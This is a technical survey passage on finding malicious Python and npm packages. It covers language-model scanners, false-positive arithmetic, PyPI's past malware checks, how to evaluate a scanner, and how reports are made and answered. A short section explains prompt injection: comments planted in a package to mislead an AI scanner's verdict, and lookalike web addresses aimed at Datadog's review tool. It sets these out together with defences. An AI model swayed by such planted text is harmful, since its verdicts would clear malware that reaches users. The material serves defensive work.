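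In a three-month field trial, PyGuard checked 8,249 new packages on PyPI and flagged 233. The researchers reported 219 that were missing from two major databases of malicious packages, and PyPI confirmed and removed all of them. The other 14 were presumably already known or false alarms. PyPI gained over 30,000 new projects a quarter in 2025, so the trial probably covered only some of the new packages.

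Guo and colleagues place the trial between March and June 2024, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4.1 until April 2025, so either the trial used an earlier model or it took place later than stated. PyPI's confirmations are still good evidence that the 219 packages were malicious, but it is unclear which version of PyGuard found them.

### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A reviewer who receives an alert wants to know which part of the package is dangerous. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested how well models identify that part, separately from how well they judge whether a package is malicious. They tested GPT-4.1 and 12 open models: four versions of Gemma, two of Qwen3, two of gpt-oss, and Llama 3.3, Phi-4, Granite 4.0 and Devstral Small. They varied the prompt style and the temperature, which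 controls how random a model's answers are.

When the models judged whether a file was malicious, their average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 for the smallest Gemma model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Most errors were false alarms. In 51% of the combinations of model and settings, fewer than half of the flagged files were malicious. But the verdict test used only 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones, so missing one malicious file lowers recall by ten percentage points. The harmless packages also had at most 260 lines of code, so the results are weak evidence of how these models would judge a library the size of LiteLLM.

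The second test used 370 malicious packages in which experts had labelled the harmful lines with 47 types of indicator, such as data theft or hidden code. The models scored 0.69 on average at recognising an indicator's broad category, but 0.48 at naming its exact type. Gemma 4 31B did best at naming the exact type, with 0.65. About 92% of the answers named at least one correct indicator, but only 0.3% were completely right.

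The models often missed indicators that depend on outside information. Recognising a lookalike name, for instance, requires knowing which packages are popular. The models also flagged attacks that weren't there, apparently because ordinary install scripts and web requests resemble code that malware uses. Some of the supposed errors were mistakes in the labels. In one package, the experts had marked a commented-out line, while the model flagged a command that would run.

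Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to select packages for human review, but not to explain what a package does. None of the 13 models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so newer ones may explain their verdicts better.

### Giving the model less to read

In the same study, models did worse on longer packages. A file may also exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with more than 100,000 downloads a week, and put the payload in a 4.5 MB file. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and warns that scanners often skip such large files.

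CASHEWS prepares JavaScript files for a language model. It decodes hidden layers, separates bundled libraries, keeps the code that leads to sensitive operations, and shortens long names and strings. In a test on 512 large files with three models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash), CASHEWS raised the share of files the scanners could analyse from 69–86% to about 99% or more. It also reduced the share of malware missed by up to 18.6 percentage points and the cost of analysis by 35%. Preparing a file took a median of 30 seconds.

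Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalTotal*, likewise send the model only the code surrounding sensitive operations. This reduced the amount of text by 94% and the cost of checking 2,168 GitHub repositories from $86.25 to $5.19. In a larger search of 120,000 repositories, they found 564 previously unknown malicious ones for $338, or about 0.3 cents per repository checked. The method should also reduce costs for published packages, although these results are for repositories.

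When checking for a compromised release, the scanner can skip whatever was already in the previous version. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes a monitor that Desimone built in an afternoon at the security company Elastic. It watches for new versions of the 15,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm, downloads the old and new versions without installing them, and sends the differences to a language model, Composer 2.

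Desimone adjusted the prompt using one real attack, on the PyPI package telnyx. Three days after he built the monitor, it flagged axios, one of the most popular packages on npm. The attackers had added a dependency that installed malware, a change that stands out in a comparison of releases but is easy to overlook in the full code. Desimone saw no false alarms, but he had told the model to report only high-confidence cases, and the trial had lasted only a few days. He calls the tool a proof of concept. To catch an attack like October's on LiteLLM, such a monitor must compare wheels as well as source distributions.

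### Text that misleads the model

A language model scanning a package reads the comments, which Python ignores. An attacker can therefore include text intended to influence the model's verdict, a technique called prompt injection. A scanner's designers can limit how much of this text the model reads and how much harm a wrong verdict can do.

PyGuard extracts only the relevant code, which removes much of the text that an attacker could use. It also checks its fixed patterns first and flags code that matches a purely malicious pattern, regardless of the model's output. CASHEWS shortens long names and strings, which an attacker can fill with anything.

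Preflight limits the model to writing the test script, and ordinary software checks that the script calls every required function. In the published tests, fixed rules decided the verdicts. Jandali and colleagues had planned to have a larger model help, but the recordings were too long for it. Desimone gave his model read-only access, so a misled model could have returned a wrong verdict but could not have changed any files.

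Datadog found a related weakness in BewAIre, its internal tool for reviewing code changes. An attacker could try to mislead the tool's language model with a web address resembling one of Datadog's own. Ordinary software now extracts every address and compares it with a list of likely imitations before the model classifies the change.

None of these measures makes a model's approval trustworthy. If a rule has found something serious, a scanner should not let the model cancel the alert without a human check.

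### Using cheap checks to select packages for expensive ones

Guo and colleagues timed several scanners. The table also includes CHASE, which Toda and Mori timed on their own hardware, so its figure is only roughly comparable.

| Scanner | Method | Time per package | Model cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Pattern rules | 4 seconds | None |
| GuardDog, before version 3 | Pattern rules | 25 seconds | None |
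| PyGuard | Stored patterns and a language model | 34 seconds | 2.3 cents |
| SocketAI | Two language models | 165 seconds | 15.6 cents |
| CHASE | Several agents | 273 seconds (median) | No fee, but needs a GPU |

CHASE can analyse ten packages at once on one GPU, which brings its effective time below 30 seconds per package. Guo and colleagues also report 579 seconds for the tool Hercule, but they class it as dynamic in one place and static in another, so that figure is a poor guide to how long sandbox analysis takes.

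Toda and Mori suggest letting fast scanners clear most packages and reserving CHASE for the rest. If a registry received 10,000 releases a day, CHASE would need about 76 hours of GPU time to examine each day's releases, or more than three GPUs running around the clock. In Toda and Mori's test, GuardDog flagged 8.2% of harmless packages. If GuardDog went first, CHASE would receive about 820 harmless releases plus the malicious ones GuardDog had caught, and one GPU could finish them in a little over six hours.

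The drawback is that later stages never examine packages that the first stage clears. GuardDog caught 85.4% of the malicious packages in that test, so the combined system could catch no more than that, although CHASE alone caught 98.4%. A more sensitive first stage may clear few harmless packages. In Guo and colleagues' test, PyPI's former malware checks caught 99.2% of malicious packages, but half of their alerts were false, even though nearly half of the packages tested were malicious.

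A first stage can instead combine pattern rules with checks for unusual changes since the previous release, and pass a release to the next stage if any rule or check flags it. SafeDep's *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale* describes a production system that similarly combines pattern rules, a search for risky capabilities and a language model. The company has added dynamic analysis to this system.

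For the most popular projects, a registry or security company could skip the first stage and have a model read the changes in every new version, as Desimone's monitor does. These projects publish few enough releases to make this affordable, and a missed attack on one of them would reach the most users.

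## Measuring a scanner: false positives and rare malware

Somebody has to check the alerts, however a team combines its scanners. Almost all uploads to PyPI are harmless, so a scanner that rarely makes mistakes can still produce far more false alerts than correct ones. Before choosing a scanner, a registry therefore has to know how often the scanner flags harmless files, as well as how much malware it catches.

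### Why precision depends on how rare malware is

Suppose researchers have a set of files and know which ones are malicious. A scanner flags some of the malicious files (true positives, TP) and misses the others (false negatives, FN). It also flags some harmless files (false positives, FP) and clears the rest (true negatives, TN). These counts give three rates:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious files that the scanner flags.
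- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless files that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its alerts that are correct.

Precision depends on the mix of files, while the other two rates do not. Let p be the share of files that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N files, pN are malicious, and the scanner flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels N:

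Precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If f is much larger than p, most alerts are false, however good the recall.

PyPI received about 3.9 million files in 2025, or roughly 10,700 a day. If 6 of each day's files are malicious, a scanner with 95% recall catches 5.7 of them on average. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 107 harmless files a day, so its precision is only 5%. Even if it caught all the malware, its precision would still be about 5%. With a false-positive rate of 0.01% and the same 95% recall, it flags about one harmless file a day, and its precision rises to 84%.

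The figure of 6 malicious files a day is an assumption, but two sources suggest it is about right. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or five to six a day, although several reports can concern the same project. In *One Detector Fits All*, a study of live uploads, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) counted 216 malicious releases in 37 days, also about six a day.

The number varies a lot from year to year. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) includes an administrator's count of 65 removals in 2019, about 27,000 in 2021 and about 12,000 in 2022. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) quoted Seth Larson, Python's security developer in residence, as saying that the amount of malware published on PyPI and removed had grown by 60% in a year. The table shows how precision changes with the assumed number, with recall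 fixed at 95% and volume at 10,700 files a day.

| Malicious files per day | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 64% |
| 6 | 5% | 35% | 84% |
| 10 (growth of about 60%) | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 74 (the average rate of removals in 2021) | 40% | 87% | 99% |

Mass uploads of malware come in bursts, so an unchanged scanner can have excellent precision in the week of an attack and poor precision the week after.

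The calculation also depends on counting files. A project that publishes 20 wheels at once can set off 20 alerts about the same code. Grouping alerts by release spares the reviewer this repetition, but the rates must then be based on releases rather than files.

### PyPI's first automated checks

In December 2019, the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind PyPI, began a project to detect malicious uploads automatically. The notes of its first meeting, *PyPI Project Kickoff* (2019), list the tolerance for false positives and false negatives among the questions the team still had to ask. In a public design discussion, *What methods should we implement to detect malicious content?*, one participant suggested starting with suspicious install scripts and having a person review them, but doubted that anyone could reliably flag ordinary library code without a good collection of malware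 samples.

PyPI introduced its malware checks in 2020. *Taming bad Python packages*, an analysis by the software-security company Chainguard, describes two. One used YARA rules to search for suspicious patterns in `setup.py`, the install script of a source distribution. The other looked for suspicious changes in project ownership. Both produced alerts for PyPI's administrators to review.

Chainguard tested the first check on a benchmark of malicious and harmless packages. The malicious ones came from two research collections, with 107 and 140 samples, and 168 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and packages without Python code. They used two harmless sets because popular packages may differ from typical ones. One set combined the 1,000 most downloaded packages with the 1,000 that have the most other packages depending on them, and the other was a random sample.

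| Packages | Number | Flagged by the `setup.py` check |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 168 | 58.9% |
| Popular | 1,430 | 33.1% |
| Random | 986 | 14.9% |

The check flagged popular packages more than twice as often as random ones, although Chainguard had expected that the popular ones might be unrealistically easy to recognise as harmless. Popular packages contained about 11 times as much code on average, so their install scripts may also have been more complicated.

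Chainguard estimated that if 20 of 20,000 weekly releases were malicious, an analyst would face more than 4,000 false alerts a week. The false-positive rate for random packages alone would give about 3,000. The check would catch about 12 of the 20 malicious releases, so even with only 3,000 false alerts, about one alert in 250 would be correct.

*Bad Snakes*, a 2023 conference paper on the same benchmark, compared PyPI's checks with two other pattern-based scanners, Bandit4Mal and OSSGadget. Their false-positive rates ranged from 15% to 97%. Vu, Newman and Meyers summarise the work in *Hunting malware on package repositories*. They explain that scanning every Python file raised recall above 85% but caused many more false alarms, because behaviour that is suspicious in an install script is often normal elsewhere. One harmless package set off 145,799 alerts.

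The researchers also tried flagging a package only if it had more than a certain number of alerts. When they set this threshold high enough to make the false-positive rate manageable, the tools caught little or no malware. Some rules worked fairly well, particularly those that looked for networking code in unexpected places. Rules that looked for programs starting other programs were less useful.

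### What administrators could tolerate

To find out what PyPI needed, Vu and colleagues interviewed a PyPI administrator, a developer of the checks and an academic researcher. The interviewees could accept some missed malware but wanted a false-positive rate of "effectively zero". Three interviews are a small sample, but only about ten people were directly involved in malware scanning on PyPI, according to the Ubuntu Security Podcast.

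Published versions of the *Bad Snakes* abstract differ on what false-positive rate is unacceptably high. The version on the conference page gives even 0.01% as too high, whereas the one on the Ubuntu Security Podcast page gives 0.1%. Dark Reading's *One-Third of Popular PyPI Packages Mistakenly Flagged as Malicious* reports that Newman, one of the researchers, considered a rate of about 0.01% necessary for a useful scanner.

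The administrators could spend about 20 minutes a week reviewing alerts, and Montaruli and colleagues cite an estimate of about one minute per alert. At 20,000 releases a week, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 20 false alerts and use up all of that time, while a rate of 0.01% would produce two.

The administrators also doubted that catching more malware was the best use of their time. Most malicious packages had few or no real users, and many of their downloads came from automated crawlers. The administrators therefore prioritized work such as software signing and multi-factor authentication. Their argument is weaker for compromised releases of popular projects, which have many real users as soon as they are published.

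PyPI stopped using the checks after about two years and removed them in May 2023. By then, outside researchers were running their own scanners, discarding most of the false alarms and reporting the remaining alerts. The administrators received fewer and better reports, and the researchers' companies gained publicity.

### What has changed since

PyPI first improved how it handled these outside reports. PyPI (2023) announced a project to build reporting tools, identify trusted reporters and set criteria for automatic takedowns. Reports from trusted reporters can now trigger an automatic quarantine, as happened when attackers compromised telnyx in 2026, according to PyPI (2026).

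In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to give the PSF $1.5 million over two years. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* (2026) reports that the plans include tools to review every upload automatically and a dataset of known malware to help design those tools. This revives the aim of the 2019 project, but with paid security staff and much better scanners.

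Some newer scanners come close to the rates that administrators wanted. In the test by Toda and Mori, CHASE wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished scanning, a false-positive rate of about 0.08%. But two errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.29%, which at PyPI's volume would mean from 1 to 31 false alerts a day.

Showing that a scanner has a very low false-positive rate takes a large test. If the true rate is f, the chance that the scanner flags none of n harmless files is (1 − f)^n. For small f, this chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need to scan about 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms. The tests of CHASE and PyGuard used fewer than a tenth as many.

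### A test on live uploads

The study by Montaruli and colleagues is one of the few to test a scanner on tens of thousands of consecutive uploads at several false-positive rates. Their detector counts features of the code, such as sensitive functions and encoded strings, and passes the counts to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The model gives each package a score, and the detector raises an alert when the score is above a threshold the user chooses. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but lets more malware through.

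MalwareBench is a 2023 research collection with roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95% of the malware in it, while a version of GuardDog before version 3 caught 6.6%. On 122,398 releases uploaded over 80 days in late 2024, the detector caught about 69% of the malware at the same false-positive rate.

A second trial in spring 2025 covered 91,949 releases over 37 days. Adding the first trial's packages to the training data beforehand raised recall at the 1% setting from 71% to 83%. The table shows the retrained detector's results at five settings.

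| Maximum false-positive rate | False alerts per day | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 743 | 96% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 247 | 91% | 2% |
| 1% | 21 | 83% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.05% | 0.9 | 36% | 69% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raised only about five alerts a day, and more than half were correct, but it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases. PyPI's administrators could have handled that many alerts, but they would have needed other ways to find most of the malware.

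Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would hide this trade-off. At the 1% setting, the detector's accuracy was 99.1%, while a program that called every release harmless would have scored 99.8%.

The study's results are probably better than a registry could expect, for two reasons. In the first trial, 11 versions of the model each produced between 1,210 and 1,220 false positives, and 1,220 was 1% of the harmless releases, so the researchers probably set the thresholds after learning which releases were malicious. A registry has to choose a threshold in advance. In both trials, the researchers identified malware from public databases and their own checks of flagged packages. A malicious release that both missed counted as harmless, so the true recall may be lower.

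A company that monitors only its own dependencies can use a much lower threshold. Montaruli and colleagues also tested the detector on 584 packages that a large software company used. These packages had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At the threshold that flagged 10% of harmless releases across PyPI, the detector raised 46 false alerts, or 1.2 a day. That is 2.9% of the 1,596 releases, so the false-positive rate also depends on which packages a team scans.

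### Why published scores are too optimistic

Many studies test scanners on roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages, which makes precision much higher than it would be on a registry. GuardDog's precision of 95.6% in the test by Gao and colleagues corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3.7%. At that rate, its precision would be about 1% if only 6 of 10,700 files were malicious.

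This conversion can also be too pessimistic. MalGuard's results in the same test imply a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms on the 64,348 live uploads that Gao and colleagues later scanned, but they found only 31 false alarms. The harmless packages in the test were all popular, while new uploads tend to be smaller and simpler, which may make them easier to recognize as harmless. A test set should resemble the files that the scanner will receive, in content as well as in the share of malware.

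Ryan and colleagues tried to account for the rarity of malware by using ten harmless packages for every malicious one. They estimated PyPI's real ratio at 73 to 1 by comparing all its projects with the about 10,000 packages in a malware archive. But a scanner of new uploads examines only each day's files, and in the example above the ratio is nearly 1,800 to 1.

### Copies and old samples

Attackers often upload the same code under dozens of names. Guo and colleagues extracted malicious code from 8,543 packages and found only 2,283 distinct snippets after removing duplicates. If researchers split such a collection at random into training and test sets, copies of the same code end up in both, and the scanner's score is inflated by detections of code it was trained on.

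Copies also distort recall when the scanner has never seen them. Suppose a test includes 40 identical packages from one attacker and five packages from five other attackers. A scanner that catches only the 40 has a recall of 89%, although it misses five of the six attackers. In the live trial by Montaruli and colleagues, the 92 malicious packages found at the 0.1% setting came from only 22 campaigns.

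Collections of malware also go out of date. Two-thirds of the malicious packages that Gao and colleagues used came from 2023. When they trained a random forest only on samples from 2021 and 2022, it missed nearly half of the malware from 2024. EA4MP did better, but its recall still fell from 91% to 71%.

False alarms increased as well. The random forest's precision fell from 97% on the packages from 2021 and 2022 to 73% on those from 2024. Since half of the packages in each test were malicious, this implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 2% to nearly 20%. At PyPI's volume, the higher rate would produce more than 2,000 false alerts a day. Some of the decline in precision may be due to the training set, which had only 1,281 malicious packages.

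Attackers also change where they put their code. Montaruli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 68.6% of malicious packages had their payload in `setup.py`. Of the 92 packages from their own trial, 38% had it there, and slightly more had it in files other than `setup.py` and `__init__.py`. A scanner that checks only install scripts would do well on the older collection but miss most of the newer packages.

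### Missing compromised releases and machine-learning packages

Malware collections consist mostly of small projects that attackers created to spread malware. PyPI's post on quarantine (2024) treats malicious releases of established projects as exceptions. A scanner can therefore have high overall recall and still detect compromised releases poorly, because a test contains so few of them.

A trained classifier may learn a shortcut that fails on compromised releases of genuine libraries. In Chainguard's benchmark, malicious packages averaged about 1,400 lines of code and popular ones about 32,000. A model could separate the two groups fairly well just by treating short packages as suspicious. It would then probably clear a compromised release of LiteLLM, which has the size and structure of a genuine library.

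None of the 584 packages in the company trial had a compromised release during the 37 days, so Montaruli and colleagues could count false alerts but could not measure recall. Waiting for live attacks is slow, so researchers have to collect past compromises or insert known payloads into copies of genuine releases on an isolated machine.

Test sets of harmless packages rarely show how often a scanner wrongly flags machine-learning packages. Sets of popular packages probably include some machine-learning ones, but the published scores do not report them separately. Ryan and colleagues took their harmless packages from the MalGuard dataset, in which the median package had 288 lines of code but the mean was 134,148 because a few were enormous. They kept only short packages, to match the size of typical malware, which would exclude most large machine-learning libraries. The Preflight study tested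 harmless packages related to AI and data science, but only 100 of them.

### A procedure for evaluating a scanner

A security team can avoid most of these problems by testing a scanner in the following way.

1. Decide how many false alerts a day the reviewers can handle, and divide by the number of harmless files they expect. A team that can check three false alerts a day could accept a rate of about 7% on the 43 daily releases in the company trial. For all of PyPI, the limit would be about 0.03%.

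2. Collect malicious releases in two groups: projects under new names and compromised releases of real projects. Include every wheel and source distribution, because an attacker may put the payload in only some of a release's files. Treat near-identical packages as one campaign, and never divide a campaign between the training and test sets.

3. For the harmless set, take every upload from a continuous period, not just popular packages. Wait several weeks before labelling them, so that researchers have time to discover malware that everyone missed at first. Then add a separate set of recent machine-learning releases, including large ones with compiled code, and report its false-positive rate on its own.

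4. Split the data by date. Train the model or write the rules using the oldest data, choose the threshold on the following month, and test on later releases without changing anything. For a scanner that uses a language model, the test should also begin after the model's training data ends, since the model may otherwise have read reports about the attacks.

5. Run the scanner on live uploads for at least a month. Report the number of alerts on a typical day and on the worst day, counted by release. Give recall and precision at the chosen threshold, along with the number of campaigns caught.

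6. Measure the time from upload to alert, including delays in the feed and the queue. PyPI receives a file about every eight seconds on average, so a scanner that takes 25 seconds per file needs at least four copies running in parallel to keep up. Report the slowest cases too. In the tests for *Bad Snakes*, the tools took a median of about two seconds per package but up to 26 minutes on Ansible, a large automation package. If the scanner times out, count the file as missed unless a later attempt flags it.

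7. Report recall separately for new names and compromised releases. Suppose a scanner catches 40 of 42 malicious projects with new names and 3 of 8 compromised releases. Its overall recall is 86%, but it missed most of the attacks on established projects. Give the number of cases as well, because even a scanner that catches 10 compromised releases out of 10 could have a true recall as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

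## Reporting a suspect release and having it confirmed

A security company's scanner cannot remove releases from PyPI. Someone has to check the alert and report it, and then a PyPI administrator usually has to agree that the release is malicious. In the modelroute example, these two steps took 105 of the 110 minutes during which people could install the malicious release.

### Checking an alert before reporting it

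Reporters keep most false alarms away from the administrators by checking suspect releases themselves first. After MalGuard flagged 144 live uploads, Gao and colleagues had two team members review each one separately, then passed the suspicious ones to a security expert from a large IT company. This procedure is sensible for a research project but too slow for a popular library that thousands of machines are installing every minute.

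Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch engineer who reported the March attack on LiteLLM, had help from the AI assistant Claude, and Willison (2026) quotes from the transcripts. Claude downloaded a fresh copy of version 1.82.8 inside an isolated container and found the malicious start-up file in it. This showed that PyPI was still serving the malicious file, which a copy from McMahon's infected computer could not have shown. Claude also suggested PyPI's security address.

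### PyPI's reporting routes

Until 2024, people reported malware to PyPI by e-mail. Each message went to all four administrators, any of whom could inspect the package and the uploader's history, remove the project and reply. Administrators sometimes overlooked a report or answered one that a colleague had already handled. PyPI acknowledged in 2023 that the process did not scale easily and made automatic takedowns impossible. That September, it moved the e-mails to a shared inbox, where administrators could assign reports to one another and close them.

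PyPI introduced two replacements in March 2024, according to its *Malware Reporting Evolved*. One was a "Report project as malware" button on each project's page. Only logged-in users can see it, which helps PyPI track reports and prevent abuse. The other was an API through which researchers' software can submit reports, though researchers have to apply for access.

Both routes quickly came into use. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the year to summer 2024, counts 498 reports through the button and 403 through the API since March. Three of the 76 reporters had each submitted more than 200 reports. The Python Software Foundation (PSF) plans to give more researchers access to the API in 2027, according to its *Announcing the PSF Security Roadmap for Python and PyPI* (2026).

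The reporting button is now at the top of the Security tab on each project's page. PyPI's *Reporting a security issue*, last updated in September 2026, reserves e-mail for flaws in PyPI itself. The PSF's roadmap, published two months later, still invites malware reports by e-mail, so someone without a PyPI account can presumably e-mail a report.

### What a useful report contains

PyPI asks for the project's address, an explanation of the problem, and a link to the malicious lines in Inspector, a website that displays the files inside a package. The link saves the administrator from searching the package.

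PyPI designed its reports around whole projects, so someone reporting a compromised release should state which versions are malicious and how they differ from the last clean one. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a malicious project usually has one release with one or two files, all part of the same attack. At that time, PyPI had not fully implemented reports about a single release or file.

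A good explanation for the invented modelroute 1.9.1 might read: "Version 1.9.1, uploaded at 09:00 UTC today, adds a start-up file that is not in 1.9.0 or the public repository. The file decodes a script that reads SSH keys and sends them to an outside server. All four wheels contain the file, but the source distribution does not. I found nothing wrong with 1.9.0." The administrator can check each statement in a few minutes. An explanation that gave only a scanner's score, such as 9.2 out of 10, would leave PyPI to do the whole investigation.

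### How an administrator checks it

The administrator looks at the reported code and the history of the project and its uploader. PyPI has added buttons for common responses, which save time and make mistakes less likely. The reporter may then receive an e-mail with the outcome, usually within a couple of business days.

Checking a report usually takes little time. In the 2024 review, PyPI reported that it had resolved over 90% of issues since August 2023 in under 24 hours, and that over 95% of those had taken less than a minute to handle. If so, most of the delay came from reports waiting for an administrator. More reviewers, or automatic action on the clearest cases, would shorten that delay far more than faster code inspection would.

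Compromised releases probably take longer than a minute to handle. An administrator has to find a few bad lines in a large library, and a wrong decision would interrupt everyone who uses it. PyPI staff also have to contact the maintainers, as they did after the attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx, to get stolen tokens replaced and agree on which releases to remove.

### Nights, weekends and holidays

In 2023, PyPI had four administrators, most of them volunteers. At the end of 2024, it had one full-time security employee and considered asking the volunteers for extra hours unsustainable. Administrators often handled reports on their phones at night, at weekends or on holidays, so PyPI kept the quarantine controls simple enough for a small screen.

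According to PyPI's 2024 review, there was no round-the-clock response team. One report waited about 100 hours over the July 4 holiday weekend. An attacker can exploit this by publishing on a Friday night or just before a holiday.

The team has grown since then. Brett Smith joined Seth Larson and Mike Fiedler on the PSF's security team in November 2026, according to the Python Software Foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026). The Python Software Foundation's *Joshua Mcshannon Joins the PSF as Infrastructure Engineer* (2026) says that another new employee will provide "much needed redundancy" for on-call rotations. But three people working 40 hours each could cover only 120 of the 168 hours in a week, even if they never overlapped and had no other duties.

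Only a few administrators can make the final decision on a malware report. The Python Software Foundation (PSF) plans to create a "Malware Triager" role for people who would manage these reports without full control of PyPI. The first triagers will be the PSF's new security and infrastructure staff. If the PSF later appoints people in other time zones, fewer reports will wait overnight.

### Response times since 2023

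PyPI has published response times for several periods, but it has not measured them in the same way each time.

| Period | Result | What PyPI measured |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2023 | Most within about 8 hours | First to last message in an e-mail thread |
| September 2023 | 80% within 1 hour, all within 12 hours | Time to respond in the shared inbox |
| August 2023 to summer 2024 | Over 90% within 24 hours | Time to resolve an issue |
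| 2025 | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours, maximum 4 days | Time to handle a report |

The first row comes from 1,303 e-mail threads. PyPI did not give the exact share meant by "most". It left out seven response times of over 14 days and threads with more than four messages, which makes responses look faster. But some threads may have continued after an administrator had removed the malware, which would make responses look slower than they were.

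The second row covers only 31 conversations. In the two weeks before the shared inbox, administrators answered 68% of messages within an hour, but 10% waited more than 12 hours. With the shared inbox, the share answered within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%, so the improvement was in the slowest cases.

The 2024 and 2025 figures are easier to compare, and they suggest that the share of reports PyPI handled within 24 hours changed little. PyPI's percentages imply that at least 680 of the 2,000 or more reports in 2025 took more than four hours to handle, including at least 160 that took more than a day. PyPI did not specify whether "handled" meant removing a project, quarantining it or rejecting the report.

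Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference, and more than 900 new projects a day. Response times for 2026 are not yet available, but the PSF has promised to publish figures comparing manual and automatic responses.

All of these times are measured from when somebody contacts PyPI. The credential stealer that went unnoticed on PyPI for more than three years could have counted as a report handled within four hours if an administrator acted quickly once someone noticed it. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) gives an idea of how much time such figures can leave out. The malicious packages it examined, published on several registries between 2015 and 2019, had been available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them.

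PyPI's 2024 review includes a chart of the time between a project's creation and each report, which fell from months and days to hours and minutes. Measured this way, a compromised release of a ten-year-old library would show a delay of ten years, so the measurement should start when the malicious version is uploaded.

The figures also give every report equal weight, although most concern new projects with few users. The same is true of malicious packages on Rust's package registry, whose team stopped writing a blog post about each one because the vast majority showed no sign of real use (Harvey, 2026, *crates.io*). The response to the March attack on LiteLLM would count as a success at the four-hour mark, despite the huge number of downloads. To show how well users are protected, PyPI would need to report compromised releases separately, with the number of downloads before quarantine.

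### How a confirmed find reaches everyone else

Quarantine does not warn people who have already installed the release. Copies can also remain on private mirrors, whose operators may remove malware more slowly than PyPI does. Users therefore need a public record that their tools can check automatically.

Python has its own advisory database, whose identifiers begin with PYSEC. The March attack on LiteLLM is PYSEC-2026-2, and the attack on telnyx is PYSEC-2026-3. The OpenSSF maintains a separate collection of malicious packages from many registries. Its identifiers begin with MAL, and the LiteLLM attack is MAL-2026-2144. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) recommends this collection as a shared source of intelligence. Both collections use the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, so the same tools can read them through the OSV database.

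A developer can query OSV for a package name and version, or give OSV-Scanner a lock file to check all the dependencies. OSV-Scanner can also run on every proposed code change and block any that add a known malicious package. These tools compare names and versions rather than code. Douglas demonstrated this with a harmless dummy package named "reuests", after a known imitation of the popular library requests. His script was meant to flag it because the name was in the database. A new malicious package with no record would pass the same check.

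GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that monitors a repository's dependencies, began issuing malware alerts for npm packages in March 2026. Help Net Security's *GitHub Dependabot malware alerts now cover eight ecosystems* (2026) reports that GitHub extended them to PyPI and six other ecosystems in August by importing the OpenSSF's records. Users must turn these alerts on. They can also set separate rules for a malicious version and for an entirely malicious package, according to GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026). This distinction matters for LiteLLM because a warning about every version would be wrong.

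GitHub publishes the imported records without human review, because a credential stealer could do damage for days while its record waited for review. To limit mistakes, the import stops and alerts staff if it contains far more records than usual, and staff can reverse a whole batch at once. Some records turn out to be wrong. The OpenSSF moves these to a folder of withdrawn reports, or marks individual versions as harmless if only part of a record was wrong.

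The databases are also incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious npm packages, some of which had no advisory. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of the campaign behind them to August 2023. Python's advisory database has a staffing problem. Matching software names to advisories often requires human help, and there are now more new vulnerabilities than the available people can handle, so the PSF is considering an overhaul.

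### The delay between a private alert and a public record

Security companies often warn their customers before a public record exists. *IntelliRadar* (2024) compared the dates in OSV with those in other sources, mainly the security company Phylum. It found 4,487 malicious PyPI packages that the other sources had recorded first and 511 that appeared on the same day. Most of the gaps were shorter than a week, and just over half were one day. These figures mainly reflect how long Phylum's findings took to reach OSV, and the delay may be different now.

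Part of the delay comes from review. The OpenSSF requires a review of every submission, even from project members, according to *How to contribute*, although it lets trusted researchers feed in data automatically. Douglas writes that most malicious packages have an OSV classification within three days, but he gives no data to support this.

There is a good case for making companies share their alerts at once. Sonatype says it blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions for its customers when it flagged them in March, but everyone else could still install them. No company detects every malicious package, either. *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 23,425 malicious packages and found little overlap between sources. Early reports to PyPI are especially valuable because agreement between trusted reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine.

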